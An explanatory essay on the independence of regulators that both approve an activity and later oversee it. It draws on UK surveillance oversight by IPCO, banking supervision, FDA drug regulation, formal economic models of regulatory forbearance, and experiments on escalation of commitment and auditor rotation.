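# Independence of regulators that both approve and later oversee the same activity

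## What a dual-role regulator is and how its work can be divided

A dual-role regulator decides whether an activity may begin and later checks how it was carried out. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) does both for covert surveillance in the United Kingdom. When an intelligence agency wants a warrant to intercept someone's communications, a minister decides first. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge working for IPCO, then reviews the minister's conclusion that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. The agency normally needs the commissioner's approval to get the warrant, as IPCO's *Authorisations* explains. In urgent cases, the commissioner reviews the warrant afterwards and can still quash it. An inspector from the same office may later visit the agency to check how its officers used the power. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires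 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the office, to carry out this oversight. In 2024 IPCO authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants and conducted 393 inspections, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

The US Food and Drug Administration does the same two jobs when it approves a medicine for sale and then monitors its safety in patients. A banking supervisor does them when it licenses a bank and then examines it for as long as it operates. Lawmakers now face the same design choice for bodies that would review AI models before release and audit them afterwards.

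An approval, such as a warrant, licence or marketing authorisation, is a decision made before an activity starts that allows it to go ahead. Later oversight means inspection, audit, monitoring or complaint handling once the activity is under way. A dual-role body is an organisation that does both for the same activity.

Much of what an inspector might find has no bearing on the approval. For example, an agency might obtain a sound warrant and then keep the intercepted material for longer than the rules allow. The inspector can report that without embarrassing the commissioner who approved the warrant. But if the file shows that the warrant was disproportionate from the start, IPCO has to find fault with its own decision. This is self-review, where judging a matter requires a body to assess its own earlier decision. If the dual role weakens oversight, it should do so mainly in cases of self-review,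 and a regulator could be strict about agencies' conduct but lenient about its own approvals.

### Three kinds of independence

People who call a regulator independent often mean independent of the party it regulates. Regulators can come to share the outlook of those they regulate, which scholars call capture. The risk is high in surveillance, because the people under surveillance do not know about it and cannot argue their side. *Effective Oversight of Large-Scale Surveillance Activities* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2021) describes "case hardening", in which overseers who hear only from security officials gradually come to identify with them.

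Independence from government depends on how a regulator is appointed, dismissed and funded. The UK Parliament's *Draft Investigatory Powers Bill* (2016), a joint committee's report on the plans for IPCO before the law passed, objected to letting the Home Secretary alone set the budget of the body that monitors her use of surveillance powers. Length of tenure also matters. David Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, held a renewable three-year post. He told the committee he did not know whether the prospect of renewal had affected the timing of any fights he might have picked with the Home Secretary, but "perhaps subconsciously it did".

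Independence from one's own earlier decisions is a separate matter, and it is the kind of independence that a dual role puts in doubt. A judge with secure tenure and no ties to the intelligence agencies may still find it hard to say that a warrant they approved last year was a mistake. Debate tends to confuse the different kinds of independence. When witnesses objected that the planned commissioners would oversee their own work, Theresa May, then Home Secretary, told the committee that they would "fiercely defend their independence". That is a good answer to the worry that ministers will pressure judges, but a weaker one to the worry that judges will be reluctant to find fault with their own warrants or a colleague's.

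The other two kinds still matter where they affect this one. Once a regulator has approved something, it shares an interest in defending that decision with the regulated party, so a regulator already close to its industry has one more reason to leave the decision alone. Funding has a less direct effect. A dual-role body pays for approvals and inspections out of one budget, which the government may control. The Home Secretary gave IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, while applications for communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and how) had risen by 31.5% between 2020 and the end of 2024. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections, slower decisions on applications, or both. Because police forces will complain about slow decisions but hardly anyone complains about a short inspection, a cut to the whole budget is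 likely to reduce later oversight more than approvals, even if nobody intends it.

### Four ways to divide the work

Separation of functions means giving approval and later oversight to different people or units, either within one body or across two. Without separation, the same staff do both jobs. The European Court of Human Rights found something close to this in its 2015 judgment in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, where the same prosecutor's office approved requests for interception and then supervised how investigators carried them out. An organisation can partly make up for a lack of separation by rotation, which means replacing the responsible reviewer or inspector after a fixed period so that someone new sees the file.

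IPCO is an example of separate units in one body. Judicial Commissioners decide on warrants, a staff team decides on requests for communications data, and IPCO's *What we do* describes a "dedicated Inspectorate" that checks how more than 600 public authorities use their powers. May had promised Parliament this separation, speaking of "two sets of people" within the office. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, however, is accountable for the communications data decisions and also oversees the inspection work. When a Judicial Commissioner refuses a warrant, the agency can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide instead, as IPCO's annual report for 2018 explains. An inspector who doubted a warrant approved in that way would be questioning a decision made by the head of their own office.

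The units also work together day to day. When a public authority wants to renew the deployment of an undercover officer, IPCO first inspects the operation, writes up its findings and then seeks a Judicial Commissioner's approval. In 2024 it did this more than ten times a month. Using the inspection to inform the next approval is sensible, but it means that later inspectors will review operations their own unit has already examined.

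The Netherlands chose to divide the work between two bodies. Under the draft plan reported by Dutch News (2016), a new commission of judges, the TIB, would assess applications to tap cables in advance, while the existing watchdog, the CTIVD, would gain powers and set up an independent complaints procedure. A draft law of August 2026 would now merge oversight of the civilian and military intelligence services into a single body (Dutch News, 2026). The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The Netherlands is building a unified system to protect against Russian espionage* adds that the new council would both review permits in advance and oversee whether operations are lawful. The government's reason for the change is the administrative burden of the present system. In September the watchdogs warned that the wider plans would let the services surveil citizens far more easily and with far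 less oversight, according to Dutch News' *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (2026). The dispute extends beyond the merger, since the plans would also let the services track anyone they consider a threat without prior permission.

Britain could have separated the two roles between different bodies, as the Dutch did. The *Report of the Independent Surveillance Review*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, recommended keeping the judges who authorise warrants entirely outside the new oversight office. The joint committee accepted that the commissioners must not appear to oversee their own work, but it did not think this "an insurmountable problem" and asked for the functions to be clearly separated within one organisation.

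A country can also keep the dual-role body whole and have outsiders inspect it. In banking, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess national supervisors against a common standard, the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). Their assessors examine a country's supervisory system and practices, which can expose a habitually lax regulator. This differs from reviewing whether the regulator should have granted a particular licence. Full independent inspection means examination by people who took no part in the approval and do not report to those who did, and it can cover single decisions as well as whole systems.

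### How common the combination is

In banking, the same authority usually both licenses and supervises banks. *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), the Basel Committee's international standard for bank supervision, allows either the banking supervisor or another competent authority to grant licences. Supervisors and central bankers representing more than 90 jurisdictions endorsed the 2024 text. The best evidence of actual practice is a footnote to the principle on transfers of significant ownership, which recognises that "in a few countries" a separate licensing authority might handle these questions, though the Committee doesn't say how many.

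Under the licensing principle, a supervisor that does not itself license banks must have the right to comment on each application and to have its concerns addressed. The licensing authority must also pass on any information that may be material to supervising the bank. The Committee evidently sees lost knowledge as the danger of separating the two jobs, and it has written these rules to make up for it. It has written no matching rule for the danger of combining them. The principle on independence requires supervisors to be free of government and industry interference, to have internal checks and balances, and to structure their governing bodies to avoid real or perceived conflicts of interest. A supervisor could meet all these requirements and still have the officials who licensed a bank lead its supervision.

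The standard does require supervisors to revisit some questions they settled at licensing. They must check that banks still meet the licensing criteria, and must reassess board members after significant events or when new information casts doubt on their fitness. If a licence turns out to rest on false information, the authorities can revoke it. Revoking a licence for this reason is less awkward for a regulator than admitting that its own staff misjudged accurate information, because it can say that the applicant deceived it.

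### The two opposing claims

Critics of the dual role hold that an approver is reluctant to expose its own mistake. In Britain they usually call this marking one's own homework. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016), one of the three commissioners whom IPCO replaced, urged the government to avoid even the perception of it. The commissioner's office had already raised with the joint committee the hard case in which serious questions arise about whether a particular warrant was appropriate and someone has to investigate them properly. The Canadian inquiry into the rendition and torture of Maher Arar raised a similar concern. According to Murray and colleagues, it stressed that reviewers should be independent of the activities they review, so that they are not co-opted when an operation they approved in advance fails.

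A regulator that approved an activity may later fail to report problems with it for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is reputation. Reporting a bad approval damages the regulator's own standing, so it keeps quiet or softens the finding. The second is that someone who once judged the evidence sufficient may read new evidence the same way and sincerely see nothing wrong. Publishing inspection results might discipline a regulator that is protecting its reputation, but it would do little when the regulator hasn't noticed the problem. In that case, someone who wasn't involved in the approval needs to review the evidence.

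Defenders of the dual role answer that an approver knows the case better than anyone else. In its annual report for 2018, IPCO wrote that its dual role gave it a level of insight "which otherwise would not exist". Judicial Commissioners regularly asked inspectors to look into particular issues on their visits, and inspectors brought back information that helped the commissioners judge later applications. At a workshop in London in March 2018, representatives of a UK oversight agency told Murray and colleagues that judges who approve warrants see every application, whereas other forms of oversight would cover only a sample.

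Neither side gave strong evidence. IPCO was praising an arrangement that its own powers depend on, and it gave no figures for faults that its inspectors would have missed without it. Much of the criticism that the joint committee heard was about public perception, and a body can work well even if it looks compromised.

Both claims can be true, because knowledge of the case affects whether a regulator notices a fault, while reluctance affects what it does next. Regulators sometimes know about a problem and choose not to act, which is called forbearance. From outside, a dual-role body that noticed every fault but reported few would look much like one that had few to report. Murray and colleagues hope to keep the knowledge without the reluctance. They favour a clear separation between approval and continuing supervision, and they think it might be enough to have separate departments with their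 own staff that share what they learn through internal briefings. They leave open whether the public would trust this arrangement or whether the work must be split between two bodies.

Testing the claims takes several kinds of evidence, because each has limits. With a formal model, researchers assume certain motives, such as a regulator's concern for its reputation, and work out when it would benefit from hiding a mistake. They cannot learn from the model how many real regulators have those motives. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to review their own decision or a stranger's, so that any difference comes from authorship, though the task is usually simplified and little is at stake. Statistics from working organisations cover decisions with real stakes, but without random assignment, inspectors who stay with a case may differ from those who move on. A court ruling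 settles what the law requires, and a court may object to a body's structure without finding that it ever covered up an error. Inquiries and case records can show who knew what, and when, in a particular failure. But governments order inquiries after disasters, so a regulator that quietly caught and corrected its own bad approval will seldom have been the subject of one.

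## What formal models predict about regulators judging their own approvals

Most of the formal work on this question comes from economists who study banks. The public may take the closure of a weak bank as a sign that the regulator misjudged the bank earlier, which can make the regulator reluctant to close it. The models differ in why the regulator cares about this, and therefore in whether its reluctance does any harm.

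### A regulator protecting its own career

Boot and Thakor (1993), in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation*, assume that the regulator cares about its reputation. In their model, a bank chooses how much risk to take in each of two periods. Its deposits are insured, so depositors have little reason to watch it, and the bank's owners gain more from a successful gamble than they lose from a failed one. The regulator can check the bank's first choice and ask for a safer one. Later it sees how much capital (the owners' stake) is left and decides whether to close the bank.

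The public is best served if the regulator closes a bank once its capital has fallen so low that the owners would choose a gamble that loses money on average. But the regulator also wants people to think it is good at monitoring, and a closure suggests that it missed a bad choice in the first period. It therefore leaves open some banks that it should close. Banks foresee this leniency and take more risk from the start, which does harm before any bank is in trouble.

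The earlier decision in this model is about monitoring, not licensing. The same logic applies to licensing if the public blames a regulator for a bad licence as it would for bad monitoring. The model also gives the regulator few options. In *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014), a later note on their model, Boot and Thakor observe that regulators now have a wider range of tools for dealing with distressed banks, which makes the conflict of interest harder to control.

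### A regulator that hides a failure for the public's benefit

Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, deal with licensing directly and replace the selfish regulator with one that wants only to maximise the economy's total output. Even this regulator sometimes hides a failure.

In one model of bank licensing, only some banks are sound, meaning that they can monitor the projects they fund. Savers do better with a sound bank than with a safe alternative, and worse with an unsound one. They cannot tell which banks are sound, so they rely on the regulator's licence. A good regulator picks sound banks more than half the time, while a bad one picks them no more than half the time. Nobody, including the regulator, knows which type it is. Its reputation is the probability that everyone assigns to its being good.

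The regulator licenses one bank in each of two periods. Partway through the first period, it audits the first bank and may find proof that the bank is unsound. Closing an unsound bank recovers more money on average than leaving it open, so the regulator would close it if nothing else were at stake. But the closure would show savers that the regulator had licensed an unsound bank. They would think less of its judgement and might refuse to put money in the second bank, even if the two banks had no dealings with each other and held different assets.

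That refusal can be bad for society, because savers receive only part of what a bank earns and ignore the rest when they decide. At some levels of reputation, the second bank is worth having but savers will not fund it. Suppose that closing the first bank would lower the regulator's reputation to such a level, but that savers would still fund the second bank if the first stayed open. Let L be the amount recovered per dollar by closing the first bank, U the average return if it stays open, W the social value per dollar of the second bank, and r the return on the savers' safe alternative. The regulator spares the first bank when

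L − U < W − r

The left side is the loss from leaving a bad bank open, and the right side is the gain from keeping the second bank in business. The regulator calculates W using its lowered opinion of itself, since it has seen the audit. Savers have not seen it, and the policy works only as long as they don't learn what it found.

How the regulator treats an unsound bank depends on its reputation. If its reputation is strong enough, it closes the bank, because savers' confidence will survive the news. With a middling reputation, it may choose forbearance and leave the bank open. With a weaker one, it may leave the bank open as a gamble. Savers will then desert the second bank if the unsound one fails, so the regulator benefits only if the unsound bank happens to succeed. Forbearance is worthwhile in fewer cases here, because the gain has to be multiplied by the chance of that success.

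A closure can also improve a regulator's reputation, because it is evidence of poor licensing but may also be evidence of good auditing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that savers think there is a 60% chance that the regulator is good, and that a good regulator licenses an unsound bank 25% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. If both are equally likely to catch an unsound bank afterwards, a closure lowers savers' estimate to 43%. If a good regulator catches 80% of unsound banks and a bad one only 20%, a closure raises it to 75%. Morrison and White prove a related general result: when good regulators are sufficiently better at auditing than bad ones, a regulator has a better reputation after closing a bank than it would if the bank had failed.

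They also ask whether the law should force a regulator to publish what it finds. Publication removes any reason to spare a bad bank, since the regulator's reputation has already been damaged. After a bad audit, publication can therefore leave society worse off than secrecy would. But it also reassures savers at the outset, because they know the regulator will close any bad bank it finds. They conclude that publication is better when the regulator's reputation is weak, that secrecy may be better when it is moderate, and that the choice makes no difference when it is strong.

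The argument for secrecy depends on the regulator's good intentions. The career-minded regulator in Boot and Thakor's model would use the same secrecy to protect itself. The two kinds of regulator would look alike from outside, so a legislature that allowed secrecy would be taking a considerable risk.

### What the bank models imply for separation and rotation

Morrison and White suggest that a separate body could decide on closures. In the United States, for example, the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency audits many banks, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation closes those that fail. A closing authority that does not care about the auditor's reputation has no reason to keep a bank open to protect that reputation. But the same body would still both license and audit banks. In the model, nobody can close a bank without hard evidence from an audit, so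 that body could still hide a licensing mistake by withholding the findings. To prevent this, the closing authority would need a right to see the findings, or someone else would have to do the audit.

Replacing the regulator after every period would remove the motive to protect a reputation, but Morrison and White note that it would also lose tacit knowledge and whatever the regulator had learned on the job. They add that public confidence depends at least as much on the system of supervision as on the people running it. If the public blames the institution rather than the individual, a newly appointed official still has a reason to defend an old licence.

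Their model also suggests the testable hypothesis that a regulator would be more lenient with banks it has supervised for many years than with new or foreign ones, because the longer it has monitored a bank, the worse the bank's failure reflects on it. If long supervision also helps it spot problems, it would know most about the banks it was least willing to close.

Regulators can also show forbearance without having a reputation to protect. In *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (Kahn and Santos, 2015), they do so in a crisis because closing banks would harm society, and banks then borrow too much. Moving the decision to a body that had never licensed the bank would not help, since that body would have the same reason to be lenient. A record of lenient decisions is therefore weak evidence that a regulator was protecting its earlier approvals.

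Another argument for separation rests on corruption rather than embarrassment. Martimort, Hiriart and Pouyet (2010), in *The public management of risk*, model a firm whose activities could cause an accident and public monitors who may be corruptible. In the model, using different monitors before and after an accident makes a later investigation more likely, helps prevent capture and improves welfare. A country confident that its officials are honest would have less reason to rely on this result.

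### Drug approval as a decision that is hard to reverse

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models approval decisions by a drug regulator whose main asset is its reputation for keeping patients safe. That reputation brings it public support, more discretion from politicians and better staff. The regulator knows how well a new drug works but not how dangerous it is. It estimates the danger from the harm observed in trials, where the total is the true rate of harm multiplied by time, plus random noise. The estimate improves the longer the regulator watches.

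At each moment the regulator can approve the drug or wait. Waiting has a drawback, because the company and organised patients both want the drug. But Carpenter assumes that an approval is impossible or difficult to reverse, which makes further information valuable. The regulator therefore waits until the expected benefit exceeds both the expected danger and the value of learning more.

The model explains caution before approval, but it assumes that withdrawal is difficult and does not show how a regulator responds to bad news after approval. *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* (Carpenter, 2006) is an essay that addresses this question without a formal model. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration's Office of New Drugs both approved drugs and held legal authority over them once they were on the market. In Carpenter's view, that office had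 the least reputational incentive to revisit its approvals. The Office of Drug Safety, which employed the agency's epidemiologists, was only a weak adviser to the Office of New Drugs.

Carpenter concedes that this effect is hard to prove. He also attributes weak oversight after approval to the FDA losing most of its leverage once a drug was on sale. As of September 2004, companies had not started 68% of the 1,191 follow-up studies they had promised. The FDA could not fine a company for this. Its only administrative penalty was to suspend the drug's approval, which would also have harmed patients who needed the drug. An independent safety office with the same powers would have had the same trouble getting those studies done, so separating oversight from approval does not solve a lack of power.

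### The case for keeping the functions together

The formal case for a dual-role body rests largely on the information it gains during approval. Two reviewers who read the same report of harm can reasonably draw different conclusions if one of them also knows where the original application was weak. The approver already knows this and can easily share what is on paper. But a separate body may never acquire the tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which of a company's assurances held up under questioning.

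Another argument is that a regulator will take more care in approving an activity if it expects to oversee it later. Carpenter's model gives some support to this. If a regulator knows it will have to correct its own mistakes in public, reversing an approval does it more harm, so it should ask for more evidence at the start. The extra care also delays useful products.

Having one body both approve and oversee an activity encourages careful approvals only if its errors are likely to come out even if it tries to hide them, or if the approvers learn something from inspections that a separate inspectorate would not pass on. An approver takes care because it expects to suffer for its mistakes, and it will suffer just as much if somebody else finds them. It may suffer more, because an outside inspector has no reason to keep quiet. A dual-role body that can hide its errors has less to fear from a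 careless approval.

### A worked example

A single calculation with invented numbers can show how reluctance and lost information compare.

A regulator has approved a product that has a 10% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. New evidence then appears that is six times as likely if the product is dangerous as if it is sound. This raises the odds of danger to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

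Suppose leaving a dangerous product in use does the public 100 units of harm, and withdrawing a safe one does 40. If p is the probability that the product is dangerous, the expected harm is 100p from leaving it in use and 40(1 − p) from withdrawing it. Withdrawal does less expected harm when p is above 40/140, or about 29%, so at 40% the regulator should withdraw the product.

Now suppose the approver also loses 50 from a withdrawal, because it amounts to admitting an error. The approver compares 100p with 40(1 − p) + 50, and its threshold rises to 90/140, or about 64%. It does nothing, even though it has read the evidence correctly and cares about the public's losses as well as its own.

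An outsider has no error to admit, so its threshold for withdrawing the product stays at 29%. But without the approval file it cannot see the full significance of the evidence, and treats it as only three times more likely if the product is dangerous than if it is safe. That puts the odds of danger at 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, so the outsider also leaves the product on the market. An outsider with the file puts the probability at 40% and withdraws the product.

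| Who decides | Estimated chance of danger | Withdraws above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver who loses nothing by admitting error | 40% | 29% | Withdraws |
| Approver who loses 50 by admitting error | 40% | 64% | Does nothing |
| Outsider without the file | 25% | 29% | Does nothing |
| Outsider with the file | 40% | 29% | Withdraws |

The outsider will withdraw the product if it can see that the evidence is at least 3.6 times as likely for a dangerous product as for a safe one, so it might not need everything the approver knows. But if the approver chooses what the outsider sees, the approver's reluctance can affect the outsider's decision too.

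The approver will still act when the evidence is overwhelming, which in this example means at least 16 times as likely if the product is dangerous as if it is safe. The dual role changes the decision only when this ratio is between 3.6 and 16. A dual-role body could therefore have a good record in obvious cases and still fail to act in many where the evidence is moderate.

In these models, the choice between combining and separating the functions depends heavily on how much the approver loses by admitting error, compared with the value of the information an outsider would lack. If that loss were below 16 instead of 50, the approver would withdraw the product at 40%, and the dual-role body would do better than an outsider without the file. The models do not supply a figure for either the loss or the value of the information.

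The approver may also face a penalty if someone later discovers that it hid an error. When the product is 40% likely to be dangerous, leaving it in use brings an expected loss of 40, while withdrawing it brings the approver an expected loss of 24 from harm plus 50 from the admission. The approver will therefore withdraw the product only if the expected penalty is above the difference of 34. It faces exposure only if the product really is dangerous, so the penalty must be above 85 if discovery is certain and above 170 if there is an even chance of discovery. A penalty that merely exceeds the loss from an admission is not enough, because the approver may never face it. But if discovery is certain and the penalty is above 175, the approver's threshold falls below 29% and it starts to withdraw products that the public would be better off keeping.

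This assumes that the approver reads the evidence correctly. Suppose instead that it loses nothing by admitting error but sincerely thinks the new evidence is insignificant, so its estimate stays at 10%. Only a penalty for exposure above 260 would make it act, and it would then withdraw every product with a 10% chance of being dangerous, with or without new evidence. It would be much better to have the evidence reviewed by someone who was not involved in the approval.

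The example also assumes that the outsider has neutral motives, which a real inspectorate may not have. If exposing another body's mistake were worth 20 to the outsider, its threshold for withdrawing a product would drop to a 14% chance of danger. It would then act on evidence only one and a half times as likely to appear if the product is dangerous as if it is safe, and many of the products it withdrew would be safe.

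## Experiments and statistics on people who review their own decisions

The formal models don't establish how much an approver loses by admitting a mistake, or whether approvers notice their mistakes at all. Psychologists and economists have studied parts of these questions in students, bank staff and hired auditors. None of these studies tested a whole agency that approves an activity and later oversees it. To do that, researchers would have to split the two jobs in some agencies, leave them combined in others and compare what the inspectors report. The existing evidence is about individuals, so it applies to an agency only to the extent that the agency behaves like the people in it.

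A lenient review of one's own decision can reflect three different effects. Suppose an inspector returns to a factory that she licensed five years ago and writes a lenient report. She may be unwilling to conclude that the licence was a mistake (commitment), she may have come to trust the manager over several visits (familiarity), or the factory may pay her employer, who wants to keep the business (financial pressure). Each effect calls for a different remedy. A colleague who had no part in the licence has no decision to defend but may know the manager just as well. Rotation brings in an inspector who doesn't know the manager, but she is still under financial pressure if the factory pays her. To isolate commitment, a study has to compare people who have the same information, acquaintance with the inspected party and pay, and who differ only in whether they made the earlier decision.

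### Putting more money into a failing choice

Laboratory experiments come closest to that comparison. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a financial officer at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others read that a different officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the first investment. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for sticking with a choice that is going badly.

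Students who had made the first choice themselves gave that division more, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). They gave the most when their choice had failed. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people invest more so they can go on believing they were right the first time.

Two teams have since repeated the experiment, with different results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) followed the original procedure closely with 400 people recruited online. Those responsible for the first choice again favoured it, by 0.41 standard deviations. But the effect was no stronger after failure than after success, which fits poorly with Staw's explanation, since someone whose choice has done well has nothing to justify.

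Dhanda and colleagues compared people who had made a failed choice with people who had inherited one, which is the comparison closest to a regulator reviewing a bad approval. Those who had made the choice gave the failing division $8.41 million on average, and those who had inherited it gave $6.99 million. The gap is 7% of the budget, and the researchers do not list it among the differences that their follow-up tests supported. Both groups gave the failing division less than half of the money. In a separate scenario about a $10 bet on when a bus would arrive, with 568 participants, the same team failed to reproduce an earlier finding that responsibility makes people persist.

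Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers. They calculated that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.26 standard deviations. Unlike Staw's students, the Polish participants did not have to write a short justification of their first choice. Regulators usually write down their reasons for an approval, so Staw's version may be closer to their work. But the participants and the language also differed, and neither replication tests whether the written justification matters.

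Earlier replication attempts also produced inconsistent results. Białek and colleagues cite one team that found escalation in simulated management decisions, another that found none in a marketing task, and a third that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one mixed result and one failure, and does not yet include the 2025 study.

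Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled the earlier research in a meta-analysis and found that personal responsibility increases escalation. But Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, point out that escalation was no greater in studies where participants had actually made the first decision than in studies where researchers merely told them it was theirs. This is puzzling, because if responsibility causes escalation, real responsibility ought to have a larger effect. The meta-analysis also predates both of the close replications, and if journals were more likely to publish positive results, its averages are too high.

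### Responsibility or preference

People who choose an option usually like it better than people who are assigned it. This preference could explain Staw's result more simply, because they might stick with the option for the same reason they chose it, not to defend themselves. In two experiments, *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that responsibility had no effect beyond this preference. Participants who agreed with the first choice but had not made it persisted about as much as those who had.

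If that is right, giving a file to a new reviewer helps only when that person might have decided differently from the original approver. An inspector with the same training and standards of evidence could be just as lenient.

Doerflinger and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. In their second experiment, 49 people at a German university played 150 rounds of a card game based on poker, for a bonus of up to €8.20. In a third of the rounds, the player decided whether to make the first bet. In the others, a computer adviser decided, either at random or by calculating the odds. The player then chose whether to bet again or quit. Before the game, the players had stated whether they would bet on each hand, so the researchers could account for their preferences.

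Players were more likely to bet again after making the first bet themselves than after the random adviser or the calculating adviser made it, even though they knew that the calculating adviser followed the odds. Their preference for a hand also mattered, but it didn't account for the whole effect. However, the study measured preference only as a yes or no, and the players' own rounds included only hands they had chosen to play, so some of the remaining effect could come from how strongly they liked those hands.

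The experiment also found a benefit of being responsible for the first bet. Betting again paid off on average when the chance of losing was below two-thirds. Players who had made the first bet stayed in too often when the odds were bad, but they were also less likely to abandon a good hand. A reviewer with no attachment to an approval might likewise be quicker to withdraw a sound one.

These results do not show whether committed people fail to look for bad news or misjudge it when they see it. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people responsible for a failing decision searched for information in the same way as everyone else, without favouring sources that supported them. In two of the four experiments, however, their judgement of what they found was biased towards investing more, which partly explained their greater persistence. For a regulator, this would mean that ordering the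 approvers to collect more evidence after approval achieves little if they also judge that evidence.

### Judging people one has chosen

In Staw's task, people decide where to put new money. An inspector mostly judges how something has performed, which is closer to staff appraisal. Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) had 298 business students evaluate a recently promoted employee after reading two years of poor performance data. One group had chosen the employee from three candidates, and the other had learned that someone else made the choice. Those who had chosen the employee consistently gave better evaluations on the same data. Here too, preference may explain some of the difference, since the first group had promoted the candidate they liked best.

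The bias can also work against the person under review. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* reports laboratory experiments in which managers rated employees they had hired, employees they had declined to hire but had to supervise anyway, and employees the experimenters had assigned to them. In all four versions, the managers' ratings were biased in favour of people they had hired or against people they had turned down. An official who argued against a licence and lost might therefore be as poor a choice of inspector as the official who granted it, and independent inspection would exclude both.

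### Auditors whom the factories choose and pay

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor. For the field experiment reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat.

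Under the ordinary system, an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common type in the sample. Auditors evidently skipped measurements and made up some of the results. Many of the readings they submitted were just below the legal limit.

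For the other half of the factories, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

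Auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported compliance 29% of the time. The changes cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a separate survey roughly six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reformed group, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Those factories risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. If the regulator had ignored the new reports, more truthful auditing would probably have done little to reduce pollution.

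In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under each system, so differences in the auditors' honesty do not explain it.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues present some evidence from outside the random comparison that paying auditors for accuracy added to the effect. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who needs factories to hire him again gains from a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally repeats his readings. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. If the fee is higher but nobody checks the work, an auditor can pocket the money and take a bribe as well. The researchers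 cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only where audits were reasonably likely.

Gujarat already had a form of rotation, which barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator also had to recertify audit teams every two years. False reports were common despite both rules. The study did not compare factories with and without the three-year limit, so the limit may have prevented even worse reporting. But the factory also chose and paid the next auditor, so changing auditors did not remove the pressure this arrangement created.

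These auditors had never approved the factories, so the experiment does not measure commitment to an earlier decision. Its results on payment also have limited relevance to public regulators, because a bank or drug company may fund its regulator through fees but usually cannot replace it with a more obliging one.

Regulators could adopt the random re-checks more easily. The people who did them came from institutions that would never audit these factories themselves, so they had no clients to win by being lenient. A regulator could likewise have outsiders repeat a sample of its inspections. This would work best where the outsiders can measure the same thing again, such as a chemical in waste water. It would work less well for judgments such as whether a surveillance warrant was proportionate, because no measurement can show which of two reviewers is right.

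### Loan officers who expect a successor

Bank lending provides evidence on rotation from people doing their ordinary jobs. A loan officer reports on how likely a borrower is to repay, and a bad report may reflect on the officer's own handling of the loan. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied the internal reports of a commercial bank that routinely moved borrowers from one officer to another. When officers expected to hand over a borrower, their reports were more accurate and contained more bad news. The bank also relied more on those reports in its lending decisions.

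Loan officers improved their reports before they were replaced, because they expected a successor to read the file. According to Hertzberg and colleagues, reporting bad news hurt an officer's career less than having a successor expose it. The 2008 version of the paper adds that when officers did not expect to be rotated, they did not report bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability.

Approvers who stay silent may be hiding a fault or may sincerely not see it. The simplest reading of the loan officers' behaviour is that they knew more than they were reporting. If they had been unaware of their borrowers' problems, an approaching handover would have revealed little, though it might have made some of them look harder. The laboratory finding about biased judgement suggests sincere error instead, and both can be true of the same person. A rotation policy addresses deliberate silence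 early, while the first officer is still in charge, but addresses sincere misjudgement only once the new officer arrives and reads the evidence afresh.

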